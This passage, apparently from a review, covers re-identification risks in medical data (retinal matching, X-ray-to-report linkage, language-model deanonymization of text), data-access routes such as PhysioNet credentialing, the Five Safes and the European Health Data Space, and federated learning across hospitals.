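Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval*, removed the near-duplicates. They trained a model to recognise individual eyes, using 227,004 photographs from a Dutch study that has followed people for up to 32 years, and tested it on eyes not used in training. For each photograph, the model searched earlier images of thousands of eyes. It ranked the correct eye first 99.7% of the time in the Dutch data, 97.2% in UK Biobank and 97.6% in an American study. For the lower-quality half of the UK Biobank photographs, it did so 93.5% of the time. Retinal photographs can clearly identify people, though Engelmann's criticism of the 2025 result may well be right.

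The Dutch model was meant to find misfiled images, and it found hundreds. Vargas Quiros and colleagues consider its use against patients highly unlikely, because an attacker would need a second set of retinal images with names attached, and clinics keep those private. They still share the model only with verified users under a licence.

A March 2026 commentary by Santos and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* makes a similar point about foundation models in general. According to AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes*, they argue that predicting a patient's age, sex or ethnicity from an image is different from identifying the patient, which takes deliberate effort and a lot of other data. Press accounts differ on what the commentary's 94% figure measures. The Week's *Can AI identify you from medical images?* quotes the commentary as citing "re-identification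 rates up to 94 per cent" for retinal images, whereas AuntMinnie gives the figure as the accuracy of the demographic predictions.

*Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* reports low success in matching genomes to photographs, even when the researchers used people's true physical traits instead of traits predicted from the photographs.

### Matching released X-rays to reports

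Hospitals sometimes publish X-rays but keep the radiologists' reports under tighter control, because reports contain more personal detail. Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models*, asked whether someone who had reports from the same patients could match each report to its image. They used three chest X-ray datasets and eight public vision-language models, which score how well a text fits a picture.

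Across all images, the best model ranked the right report first only 0.40% of the time. But an attacker can ignore difficult images and use any information the hospital published with the easy ones. The researchers therefore compared each image only with reports that matched its sex, five-year age band and X-ray view, then selected the 100 images for which the top-ranked report had the largest lead over the second. The table gives the best model's results on ReXGradient-160K, a dataset from 70 institutions.

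| What the attacker uses | Correct matches among the 100 chosen images |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 2.0% |
| Sex, age band and view alone | 25.0% |
| Model with sex, age band and view | 67.7% |
| The same, with 5% errors in each attribute | 41.3% |
| The same, with the right report missing for a quarter of images | 56.0% |
| The same, searching all 123,100 studies instead of about 24,600 | 37.2% |
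| Model with sex, age band, view and year of the X-ray | 99.1% |

Adding the year raised the share of correct matches to 99.1%, largely because it cut the typical number of candidate reports from 327 to 24. This is a worst case, not a typical rate, because only one of the three datasets gives a usable year and the 100 images are fewer than 1 in 250 of those the researchers could have chosen. With the 1,000 most confidently matched images and no year, the rate was 28.7% on the dataset with a usable year, 14.9% on MIMIC-CXR and 6.4% on CheXpert Plus.

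An attacker would face two further obstacles. The model's confidence did not indicate whether the collection contained the right report, so an attacker with an incomplete collection would make wrong matches without knowing it. Matching an image to a report would also reveal the patient's name only if the report or its accompanying records included it.

A hospital can run the test with little effort because it already knows the correct matches and doesn't have to train a model. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest comparing different sets of published attributes, counting images that have only one candidate report, and measuring the rate for the most confident matches as well as the average. Rewording the reports hardly helped. Reducing each report to a list of 14 findings cut the rate for the 1,000 images from 28.7% to 2.0%, but it also removed details such as measurements and which side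 of the body was affected.

### Identifying people from what they write

Before language models, identifying someone from free text usually took a skilled investigator several hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could do this work. The researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages, removed the direct identifiers and gave a summary of each user's posts to a language model that could search the web. The system named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

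People who link their real names to an account have probably not tried hard to hide, so these profiles were easier to identify than most. A better comparison for clinical text is a set of 125 interviews with scientists that Anthropic published after partly redacting them. Lermen and colleagues tested the system on 33 interviews in which the scientists discussed their past research. They judged that it identified nine scientists correctly and two wrongly, though nobody could confirm all the matches.

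None of this text came from hospitals. The success rate would probably be lower for discharge summaries, because a hospital stay usually leaves fewer traces on the web than a career does. It could still be high for patients who write publicly about their illness or whose accident was in the local news. At these prices, a hospital could test 500 of its own notes for $500 to $2,000, provided it used a system that kept them confidential.

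### Links that people have made

Confirmed links to open or leaked health data are rare, and most come from researchers or journalists. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* describes one made by a Canadian national broadcaster, which had obtained the government's database of suspected drug reactions through an access-to-information request. The broadcaster used published obituaries to identify the record of a 26-year-old woman who had died, contacted her family and used her death as an example in a broadcast about the drug. The family had not chosen to have her record traced, though the story may have served the public.

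In March 2026 the Guardian tested, with a volunteer's help, whether participants could be identified in UK Biobank data that researchers had accidentally posted online. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, the reporter found the volunteer's hospital diagnoses using her month and year of birth and details of one major operation. UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, replied that she had supplied the matching facts herself, and that in 14 years of sharing data there was no evidence of any participant being "unwillingly identified". The two accounts are compatible, because the test showed that anyone who knew those facts, as relatives and colleagues often do, could link the record to her, while Collins was referring to known cases of identification.

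*Machine learning for healthcare that matters* likewise reports no known re-identification of anyone in MIMIC since its first release in 1996.

### Should the lack of known cases settle the matter?

Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022), in *Global healthcare fairness*, argue that the scarcity of known re-identifications should be given a lot of weight. They searched the medical literature and found 65 papers, which contained few reports of publicly re-identified patients. They also searched more than 10,000 US publications for news stories about re-identification between September 2016 and September 2021. Of the 186 stories they found, 23 concerned actual cases, and none of those involved health data.

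They also explain why criminals might not bother to re-identify patients. Stolen hospital records come with names, addresses and Social Security numbers, which are useful for fraud, while a de-identified dataset offers only clinical details that take work to link to anyone. Hacking accounted for 72% of the US health data breaches they examined. The argument is strong for fraud, but it applies much less to an abusive former partner or a reporter pursuing a politician, who wants one person's diagnosis and already knows a good deal about that person.

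Their searches could also have missed cases that were kept secret. An employer who looks up a job applicant in a public dataset has every reason to hide it, and the applicant will never learn why the offer didn't come. The searches are therefore good evidence against large-scale abuse, since extortion of thousands of patients would have made the news, but poor evidence about individual snooping. The news search also covered only one country and five years, so it could not have found the earlier Canadian broadcast.

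Attacks have also become cheaper since the search ended in 2021. Seastedt and colleagues knew about the chest X-ray matching and answered that it doesn't identify anyone without a second source that names the patient. That is still true, but a language model can now search the web for that source for a few dollars. A long record of safety from when attacks cost more is therefore a weaker guide to the next ten years.

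An acceptable average risk may also hide a high risk for the patients with the most to lose from exposure. People with rare diseases, the very old and members of small local minorities are more likely to have unique records. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* finds a similar pattern in attacks on trained models, which succeed disproportionately often against under-represented groups.

Seastedt and colleagues reply that withholding data harms patients too. Models trained only on data from rich countries may work badly elsewhere, and stricter rules would make it harder for hospitals in countries such as Uganda or the Philippines to contribute. They would rather punish people who re-identify patients than limit sharing. They concede that no data directly support their prediction about poorer countries, though it is plausible, since complying with privacy rules takes money and staff time.

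In *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, Luc Rocher, who led the 2019 study of uniqueness, and Jessica Morley share this concern about fairness but reach a different conclusion. They point out that 1.5 million people in England opted out of sharing their records during the row over care.data, a planned national database that the government scrapped in 2016. Minority ethnic groups are already among the least willing to share their data. If a leak drives more of them away, careless sharing will produce the same unrepresentative datasets that Seastedt and colleagues fear from too little sharing.

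Neither side can measure the harm it worries about most, because secret re-identification and treatments that nobody developed both leave few traces. There are options between posting data openly and locking them away. Seastedt and colleagues' main example of successful open data is MIMIC, whose users must sign a data use agreement. Its clean record is therefore better evidence for sharing data with vetted users than for posting the same files publicly.

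## Choosing who gets access and where they work

Once a hospital has cleaned and tested its data, it has to decide who may use them and on whose computers. With open download, anyone can take the data. With credentialed access, users prove who they are, complete training and sign a data use agreement before they download them. Some archives also judge each proposed project before they release a copy, as the US National Cancer Institute does with its lung-screening scans. In a secure research environment, users log in to a workspace that the hospital or another data holder controls, analyse the data there and take out only results.

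| Route | What it prevents | What it costs | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | Nothing after release, so patients depend on what the holder removed | Hosting; usually free to users | Minutes |
| Credentialed access | Use by people who won't give their names or sign an agreement | Staff time to check applicants; often free to users | Days to weeks |
| Download after project review | Also projects that the reviewers reject | Reviewers' time; sometimes a fee | Weeks to months |
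| Secure research environment | Also most copying of patient records | Computing, security and staff to check results; often a fee | Often months |

Every route except the secure environment leaves a copy on the user's computer, where the data holder can't see what happens to it. UK Biobank let researchers export participants' data until 2024, when it told them to work only on its platform. Many groups still hold older copies, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*. The recommendations, which came after sellers advertised UK Biobank data, include removing those copies and automatically blocking all further downloads of participants' records. Without that block, the platform evidently relied partly on researchers following the 2024 instruction.

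### PhysioNet's credentialing, step by step

PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?* describes a four-step process for getting access to MIMIC and some other collections, with separate checks on the applicant and on their training.

1. The applicant creates an account and gives personal details and a reason for wanting the data. An institutional email address helps staff confirm where the applicant works, as does a linked ORCID profile (an online researcher ID).
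2. The applicant names a reference. Students and postdocs give their supervisor, according to Georgia Tech's *April 16, 2026 BME-Sponsored Biomedical STAR-AI Hackathon*. PhysioNet emails the reference, and a reference who doesn't reply can hold up the application.
3. The applicant takes an online course on human research and data privacy, then uploads the completion report. PhysioNet's *CITI Course Instructions* recommends one called "Data or Specimens Only Research". It is free to anyone who registers as an MIT affiliate, whatever their own institution.
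4. The applicant signs the data use agreement on the dataset's page and can then download the files. MIMIC's own instructions recommend analysing the data through a cloud service instead.

Approval typically takes one to two weeks, although PhysioNet (2022) once warned of delays of up to 45 days when applications surged. It is quick partly because staff check the applicant and give the study little scrutiny. The applicant states a general purpose, and nobody approves each later analysis.

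Each person must apply separately for access to MIMIC, so a professor can't share it with a class. Users also can't publish a patient's note or scan in a paper without that patient's explicit consent, which they can't get in practice because they don't know who the patients are.

Other sites have adopted parts of the process. The uploader of one dataset on Hugging Face asks applicants for a link proving they passed the same course. The link shows that somebody passed the course, but no supervisor confirms who the applicant is.

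### Sending records to online language models

A researcher who pastes a MIMIC note into an online chatbot gives a patient's record to an outside company. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) explained that the data use agreement forbids this, including when software sends the text automatically through a programming interface. PhysioNet did suggest a few services at the time, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, provided that users opted out of human review of the data.

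In its current rule, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), PhysioNet recommends no particular service and strongly advises researchers to run models on their own machines. Anyone who uses a cloud service must confirm that the provider keeps none of the data, doesn't train on them and doesn't let its staff read them. PhysioNet says it can't verify any provider's practices and warns that even a provider that promises "zero data retention" may log or cache the text.

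The researcher is therefore responsible for something only the provider can really know. Running a model locally avoids the problem and is often practical. Burkin's de-identification model, for example, needs only one graphics card. The rule is also easy to break by accident, because many AI coding assistants send the contents of open files to the company that runs the assistant. A researcher who opens a table of patient data in such a program may share it without pasting anything.

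### What a data use agreement can enforce

PhysioNet's agreement for credentialed data has ten short clauses. The user confirms having done the training, states a general purpose and promises:

- not to try to identify any patient or institution, and to take care not to reveal one in a publication
- not to share access with anyone else, and to keep the data secure
- to report promptly any detail that might identify someone
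- to use the data only for lawful scientific research
- to publish the code behind any results they release openly.

Either side can end the agreement at any time, but the user's obligations continue.

The reporting clause is useful because thousands of readers will find surnames that the software missed, and PhysioNet can then correct its file. The code clause helps others check results, but researchers may accidentally post data along with their code, as happened with UK Biobank.

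The agreement sets no fine, gives PhysioNet no right to inspect a user's computer, and doesn't require the user to delete the data when the agreement ends. PhysioNet can close the user's account or complain to their employer. It could also sue, but it would have to show who leaked the file, and the user may live in another country. The patients are not parties to the agreement and would probably struggle to rely on it in court.

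Such a promise works best on people with something to lose, like a doctoral student whose supervisor vouched for them. It does much less to stop someone who applied under a false name or will never need access again.

### The Five Safes

The UK's Office for National Statistics developed the Five Safes, a framework that many data holders now use to plan access. HDR UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* defines each part:

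- Safe projects are appropriate, ethical and of public benefit.
- Safe people are trained and accredited researchers.
- Safe data contain no more identifying detail than necessary.
- Safe settings are secure, controlled places to work.
- Safe outputs are results that somebody has checked for personal information before release.

MIMIC and Our Future Health apply the framework differently. The second column draws on Our Future Health's *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe*.

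| | MIMIC on PhysioNet | Our Future Health |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | User states a general purpose | Independent board reviews every project |
| People | Identity, reference and training | Checks on the researcher, the organisation and the country |
| Data | De-identified | De-identified |
| Settings | User's own computer or cloud account | Secure environment only |
| Outputs | User promises to take care | Results leave through an "airlock" |

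Strength in one part of the framework can make up for weakness in another. A hospital might cut admission dates to the year in an open file but keep exact dates in a secure environment, where the public can't search them. However, the framework sets no minimum standard, so a data holder can claim to meet all five parts even if its staff approve every result without checking it.

### How the European Health Data Space will work

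*Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) created the European Health Data Space, which will give researchers a common permit system for reusing health records. Each EU country must name at least one public authority, called a health data access body, to decide on applications.

Hospitals can usually decline to share data at present, but the regulation takes away some of that choice. Data holders must describe their datasets for a public catalogue, check the descriptions every year and supply the data when an access body asks. They have three months to supply it, and the access body can extend this by another three. These duties cover 17 categories of data, including patient records, insurance claims, disease registries and biobanks.

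A data holder can't refuse access just because the data contain trade secrets. It must identify them, and the access body decides how to protect them. If the risk to the secrets is serious and the body can't protect them adequately, it must refuse access. A holder that deliberately obstructs the system or misses the deadline can face a penalty for each day of delay.

Holders must instead make non-personal data available to everyone through trusted open databases, so open download remains the expected choice for a truly anonymous file.

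### Permitted and banned purposes

Any person or company can apply for data. Applicants can use the data for teaching, for improving care and for research that contributes to public health or to the quality and safety of care. Research explicitly includes developing products and training or testing AI systems. Only public bodies can use the data for public health protection, policymaking and official statistics.

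The regulation bans using the data for decisions that harm the people concerned. An employer can't use them to decide on job offers, and an insurer can't use them to exclude people or raise their premiums. The regulation also bans using the data for advertising or to develop harmful products such as tobacco. A company could therefore train a commercial model to read mammograms, but not one to identify unprofitable insurance customers.

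### From application to export

An applicant names everyone who will see the data, explains the purpose and expected benefit, and lists the data, software and computing power needed. The access body supplies anonymised data unless the applicant shows that anonymised data would not be good enough. In that case it supplies pseudonymised data, and the key stays with the body or a trusted third party. One application can cover several countries, but each country decides on access to its own data.

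*D7.1 Guideline on how to use data in a secure processing environment* (Schlünder, Bodi and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers to check before they apply that their analysis can run in such an environment, because some fees are due on application. Applicants may also propose a particular environment and give reasons.

The access body has three months to decide on a complete application. The holder then has three months to supply the data, and the body has two more months to make them available. That adds up to eight months, or 14 if the body uses both extensions, and the body can also set a longer period for the last stage. Preparing the application and any ethics review take extra time.

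Users then work inside the secure environment. Each has a personal login that gives access only to the data covered by the permit, and the system logs what they do. They can bring in their own data only if the permit allows it.

After finishing the analysis, the user asks to download the results, and the access body checks them for personal data. For example, a table of surgical complications might show a single patient in one cell, a man in his thirties at a small hospital. Anyone who knows him could learn that he had the complication, so the access body would merge the cell with others or remove it.

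Results that are safe separately can reveal private information when combined. If one table shows 14 complications among 80 women and a revised one shows 13 among 79, the woman missing from the second table had a complication. A checker therefore has to compare each request with earlier ones. Checking a trained model for memorised details is harder.

Users must publish their results within 18 months of finishing, and the results can contain only anonymous data. If they find something significant about a person's health, they tell the access body, which passes it to the holder. The holder then informs the patient or the patient's doctor, unless the patient has asked not to know. A permit lasts up to ten years, and the body can extend it once by up to ten more. The body must delete the data within six months after the permit expires.

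Someone who needs only a few statistics can send a data request instead. The access body runs the analysis and returns anonymous figures without showing the applicant any records.

### Penalties and start dates

The regulation forbids users from re-identifying anyone or trying to. An access body can fine a user up to €20 million for this, for taking personal data out of the environment, or for using data for a banned purpose. For a company, the limit is 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The body can also withdraw the permit and exclude the user from the system for up to five years.

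These penalties are much stronger than any in PhysioNet's agreement. The logs also make it easier to find out who broke the rules, but they won't record a user who memorises or photographs a patient's details on the screen, so the environment still depends partly on choosing trustworthy people.

The permit system starts on 26 March 2029 for most data. On 26 March 2031 it extends to genomes and other molecular data, data from clinical trials and research cohorts, and data on social and environmental influences on health. Countries can add stricter safeguards for genomes and biobanks. Patients will have a right to opt out.

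Countries must name their access bodies by 26 March 2027. By the same date, the European Commission must set binding technical requirements for secure environments and publish templates for applications and permits. The TEHDAS2 project has drafted specifications to help prepare for this. *M7.4 Draft technical, functional and security specifications of Secure Processing Environments* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2025) presented a first version, and TEHDAS2 published new specifications on 5 June 2026. They are meant to give every environment the same security requirements and basic services, but they are not binding until the Commission adopts its own rules.

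The Commission released two draft implementing regulations for comment in 2026. The first specifies what holders must include in their dataset descriptions, and was open for comment from 14 April to 12 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on draft implementing regulation on minimum metadata elements*. The second, open for comment throughout September, covers HealthData@EU, the network that will connect the national systems. According to Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU*, it includes an IT tool through which access bodies can tell each other about enforcement. Access bodies would then be able to see when another country has excluded a user.

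Schlünder and colleagues stress that the new system will not replace existing ways of sharing data. A European hospital could still offer credentialed downloads after 2029 if it has a legal ground for them.

### What researchers lose in a secure environment

Delay is the most obvious drawback. An eight-month wait uses up a large part of a doctoral student's time, and, as Obermeyer argues, slow access stops the riskiest ideas first. The regulation lets countries appoint trusted data holders, which assess applications and run their own secure environments. The time limit for a decision is longer under this arrangement, because the holder and the access body get two months each, compared with three in total under the ordinary procedure. But the data doesn't have to be sent to the access body first, which might save time later.

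Users may also have to pay fees, which can cover assessing the application, preparing the data and the holder's own costs. Fees must be proportionate to these costs, and the applicant must get an estimate before the body issues a permit. Countries can offer discounts to universities and very small firms, but only to those in the EU. A university in Uganda could therefore pay more than one in Germany. Holders can do more for researchers in poorer settings, as UK Biobank does by giving them free computing time.

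A researcher who downloads data can use any software and any graphics cards the university owns. In a secure environment, the provider decides which tools to install and how much computing power to offer. Researchers can still work with large models there, as Foresight showed, so the main obstacle is probably deciding who pays for the hardware.

Foresight also shows that researchers who work on somebody else's computers can lose access to their own results. When NHS England suspended the team's access, their results stayed inside the system. For patients, this control is a strength, since a data holder that finds a problem can stop all use at once.

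Other scientists may find it hard to check published work, because they need their own permits and the original data may be gone. If the user asks, the access body can keep the instructions for rebuilding the dataset. OpenSAFELY, the platform for English GP records, has users write their code on dummy data and run it remotely on the real data, which leaves a record of the analysis that others can read. This works well for standard statistics but less well for exploratory work, where people often need to look at unusual cases.

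medConfidential, which is usually critical of data sharing, supports well-run environments because they let researchers attempt ambitious work without breaking promises to patients. The Commission has meanwhile asked how it could make the new system simpler. ESWI's *Implementation dialogue on the European Health Data Space Regulation* describes a meeting in June 2026 at which industry, researchers, healthcare providers and patient groups discussed the main difficulties they expect. The complaints seem strongest where the data carry little risk, because patients then gain almost nothing from the delay.

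### The UK's rules for genomes and its new data service

Britain began moving away from downloads earlier. HDR UK's *Trusted Research* (2020) described a shift from releasing data to giving analysts remote access, and the UK government's *Secure data environment for NHS health and social care data* (2022) set out how secure environments would become the default way to access NHS data in England.

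Genomics England, a government-owned company, holds genomes in an environment that its *Privacy notice* calls "a reading library not a lending library". An independent committee controls access, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Genomics*, and researchers abroad can log in only from countries that meet the company's conditions.

In July 2026 the government set similar expectations for the other holders of human genomes that it funds. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) covers how they should decide on applications, which security requirements apply, and what to consider when an applicant is outside the UK. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) describes the guidance as relying on secure environments, controls on international access and the Five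 Safes. The guidance is not a statute, but holders that depend on government money have good reason to follow it. In the US, by contrast, the NIH refuses all institutions in six named countries.

The government is also planning a Health Data Research Service, announced in 2025 with the Wellcome Trust, a research charity. It wants the service to give researchers a single route to NHS data, so they no longer have to apply to several bodies. medConfidential points out that the service has funding for only five years. Many studies of ageing or cancer follow patients for longer, and their researchers will need to know who will run the environment afterwards.

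### Choosing a route for three datasets

Suppose a US hospital wants to share 20,000 ten-second ECGs. Each has the patient's sex, ten-year age band and diagnosis, with no dates and no code linking it to other files. The hospital could reasonably choose open download. To identify a patient, an attacker would need another ECG of the same person with a name on it, and would learn little beyond a heart diagnosis. Researchers would gain a test set that anyone could use the same day.

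An EU hospital would find open download harder to justify. Each trace is probably unique, and other hospitals and smartwatch companies hold ECGs with names attached. Unless the hospital can show that nobody is reasonably likely to match its traces to these, the file is personal data, and credentialed access with a proper legal ground would be safer. Either hospital should drop open download if it wants to link the ECGs to admissions and blood tests, because the file would then reveal much more about anyone identified from it.

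The second dataset is 500,000 notes from intensive care. Even good de-identification software would leave thousands of identifiers in them, which rules out open download. Credentialed access is defensible, since MIMIC has shared notes this way without any known re-identification.

A secure environment would still be the better choice if the hospital can afford one with enough graphics cards to run language models. When a user finds a missed surname there, the hospital can remove it once for everybody, whereas a correction never reaches every downloaded copy. If the hospital can't afford such an environment, it could offer credentialed downloads and require users to run models locally. Before doing so, it should test a sample of its notes with a language model that can search the web.

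The third dataset is 50,000 whole genomes with health records. These belong in a secure environment, with a committee to review each project and staff to check every result. De-identification does little to protect the data. A leak would also affect the participants' relatives, who share much of their DNA and never agreed to take part, and it would matter for decades because genomes don't change. Statistics need careful checking because somebody who already has a person's genome could use detailed tables to work out whether that person was in the study.

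The wait will put off some researchers who would have made good use of the genomes. The hospital can help by openly publishing a list of the variables, the number of participants with each disease and a small invented dataset in the same format. Researchers could then check whether the data suit their question, and write most of their code, before they apply.

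## Training across hospitals without pooling the records

A secure environment gives researchers access to one data holder's records. Some studies need data from many hospitals, which often can't lawfully send their records to a common store. Federated learning lets the hospitals train one model together while each keeps its own records. They exchange only the model's weights, or changes to those weights. *Privacy-preserving decentralized learning methods for biomedical applications* credits McMahan and colleagues with introducing the method in 2016.

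### One round of training

A typical project goes through six steps:

1. The hospitals agree on what the model should predict and convert their data to a common format. Many use OMOP, a standard layout for health records, so that one query finds the same kind of patient at every site.
2. A central server sends every hospital the same starting model.
3. Each hospital trains that model on its own patients for a set number of passes through the data, called epochs.
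4. Each hospital returns its new weights and the number of patients it used.
5. The server averages the weights, and the result becomes the next starting model. The hospitals repeat steps 3 to 5, which make up one round, until the model stops improving.
6. Each hospital tests the model on patients it kept out of training.

The Cancer AI Alliance, a group of US cancer centres, works this way. Each centre trains on roughly 70% of its patients and tests on the other 30%, according to Fred Hutch (2026), one of the members.

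The usual rule for step 5 is federated averaging, which gives each hospital influence in proportion to its number of patients. If hospital 1 has n₁ patients and returns the weight w₁, and so on for K hospitals, the new weight is:

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_K w_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

Suppose three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patients return 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one weight. The new weight is (200 + 1,200 + 3,000) / 10,000 = 0.44. A plain average would be 0.37, because it counts the smallest hospital as much as the largest. The server does this calculation for every weight in the model, and there may be millions.

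Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues (2026), in *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP*, timed federated training between one site in the UK and one in Thailand. Training a chest X-ray model for 50 rounds took about 11 hours. After the first round, each round lasted 12.4 minutes. The UK computer finished its share in just over two minutes and then waited for the slower Thai one, while averaging the two sites' updates took a fifth of a second. The X-rays were artificial. The sites trained only the model's small final layer, so very little had to cross the network. Sending the whole model to Thailand at the start added about 16 minutes to that site's first round.

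### When hospitals differ

Averaging works best when the hospitals have similar data, which they rarely do. One may treat sicker people or use a different make of scanner, and two may record the same disease under different codes. During local training, each hospital's model shifts to fit its own data, and the average of several such models may not fit any hospital's patients well. Researchers call this client drift. Hospitals can limit it by training for fewer epochs before each average, but they then need more rounds of averaging.

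Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026), in *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, trained a model at three German university hospitals to outline tissue on bowel-cancer slides. They used public slides, from Cologne for the Cologne and Essen hospitals and from Munich for Leipzig. The model's Dice score, which measures overlap with an expert's outline on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.822 in Cologne, 0.748 in Essen and 0.691 in Leipzig. They suggest that client drift caused the differences, but the hospitals had only 12 training cases between them, so chance could explain much of the gap.

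The main corrections change either the local training or the part of the model that the hospitals share:

- FedProx adds a penalty that grows as a hospital's model moves away from the shared one.
- SCAFFOLD estimates how each hospital's data pull the model off course and corrects every training step for it.
- FedBN leaves the layers that rescale the signal inside the model with each hospital, which helps when scanners produce images of different brightness or contrast.
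- FedPer shares most of the model but lets each hospital keep its own final layers.

These methods don't always help. *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data* (Manjah, Remacle and colleagues) compares FedPer with plain averaging for predicting which patients return to hospital within 30 days. FedPer raised the weakest site's score from 0.757 to 0.822 in one of three test settings, but lowered the score slightly in the other two.

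A label that means different things at different sites is harder to correct for. *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction* (2026) describes a model trained by England's blood donation service and an Amsterdam hospital. Both defined iron deficiency by the same level of ferritin, a protein that stores iron, but the donation service was screening donors while the hospital was testing and monitoring patients. FedMAP, which gives each site its own model guided by a shared one, beat averaging the sites' models by dataset size on every reported measure. The paper advises projects to describe the clinical origin of their labels, since two sites can have the same share of positive cases for different reasons.

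### The large medical projects

During the COVID-19 pandemic, 20 institutions around the world trained EXAM, a model that uses a chest X-ray, vital signs and blood results to predict how much oxygen a patient will need. Flores, Dayan and colleagues (2021) first reported it in a preprint, *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients*. The version published in *Nature Medicine* later that year reported an average AUC above 0.92 for predictions 24 and 72 hours ahead, 16% better than the average for models each trained on one site's data.

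The Federated Tumor Segmentation project (FeTS) was larger. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) used scans of 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents to train a model that outlines glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They started from a model trained on 231 public cases. Federated training raised the Dice score by 33% for the tumour core, which surgeons try to remove, and by 16% for the whole tumour. On patients from six hospitals not involved in training, the gains were 27% and 16%. The team then released the model publicly.

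Two of their other findings weaken the case for such a large federation. An earlier version of the model, trained on 2,471 patients at 35 sites, did about as well on outside scans as the final one. So did a combination of four models that the largest centres had trained separately, starting from the same public model. A few big hospitals might therefore have got most of the benefit by each training a model and exchanging it once.

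Far fewer sites have trained together in the newer deployments. *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer* describes eight German university hospitals training a heart CT model over 20 rounds of ten epochs each. RACOON, a German radiology network, has its software at all 38 of the country's university hospitals, but Garcia-Dias and colleagues point out that its published federated training used six of them and 582 scans.

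The Cancer AI Alliance opened its platform in 2025 with eight projects and de-identified records of more than a million patients, according to Dana-Farber, another of its members. In March 2026 the alliance was still testing it. One project aims to predict which patients whose cancer has spread to the bones would benefit from early radiotherapy. Clemens Grassberger, who leads the project, expected a model within months but was cautious after seeing many approaches fail over the previous 15 years.

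The National Cancer Institute (2026) is building another US network. It tested connections with three cancer centres in 2025 and is funding four in 2026. These centres will exchange LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adapt a large model to a task, so they don't have to send the large model back and forth in every round.

### Comparing federated, pooled and single-site training

*Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 studies with 8,149 comparisons, mostly of federated models. Pooled training gave better accuracy than decentralized training in 78% of comparisons, but the two were practically level on AUC, with pooling ahead in 51%. A likely reason is that accuracy depends on the cut-off above which the model flags a patient, and one cut-off may not suit every hospital, while AUC measures only how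 well the model ranks patients.

The difference between the pooled and federated models was usually small. Where both scored at least 0.80, pooling added a median of 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the measure. But in up to 18% of comparisons, only the pooled model reached 0.80.

Federated models were more accurate than single-site models in 83% of comparisons. Where the single-site model scored below 0.80 and the federated model reached it, the median gain was between 7.6 and 27 points. Garcia-Dias and colleagues argue that single-site models are the more relevant comparison, because hospitals that can't pool their records would otherwise have to train alone.

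The gain from federated training depends heavily on the size of the hospital. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, used records of 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federated training raised the average AUC by 0.06 for a small neural network and by only 0.002 for logistic regression, a simpler method with few weights to learn. The significant gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients.

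Federated learning may do little to improve predictions for a large registry's own patients. In *Applying federated learning for prediction of 1-year mortality in colorectal cancer*, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues trained one model on Danish and Norwegian data. On Danish patients it had an AUC of 0.805, against 0.806 for a model trained in Denmark alone. On Norwegian patients it had an AUC of 0.791, against 0.802 for the Norwegian model. The federated model's advantage was that it worked in both countries, whereas the Norwegian model's AUC fell to 0.784 on Danish patients.

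### Why few projects reach routine use

Most published federated learning studies run on one computer, where researchers divide a dataset into parts, treat each part as a hospital and simulate the exchange. This tests the mathematics but avoids the practical problems. Garcia-Dias and colleagues cite a review of 107 healthcare studies, of which ten reported deployment in real clinical settings. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* reports a share of 13% among the studies it reviewed. In *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, nine of 22 studies used real data from several sites and six tested the model on a site left out of training or on outside data.

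Even projects that run on real networks often use test data. The German pathology project used public slides and the UK–Thailand project used artificial X-rays, so neither shows that hospitals would approve the same work on their own patients' data.

Hospital firewalls often obstruct this kind of training by blocking connections from outside computers. In *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026), a study of children's radiotherapy scans, a Heidelberg site and a Utrecht site could not connect directly, so they passed the model back and forth through a cloud storage folder. Babendererde and colleagues used a relay outside every firewall. In FLIP, the UK–Thailand platform, each hospital's computer contacts the server to get its tasks, so the hospital doesn't need to accept incoming connections.

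Joining a network also takes a lot of work. Garcia-Dias and colleagues report that a researcher using FLIP had to write only one database query and upload the training code, but each hospital first had to install the software, pass a security review, convert its records to OMOP and connect its image archive. Once a network is running, its speed depends on the slowest site. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* describes a melanoma project whose experiments took several days, partly because the sites' computers were so unequal.

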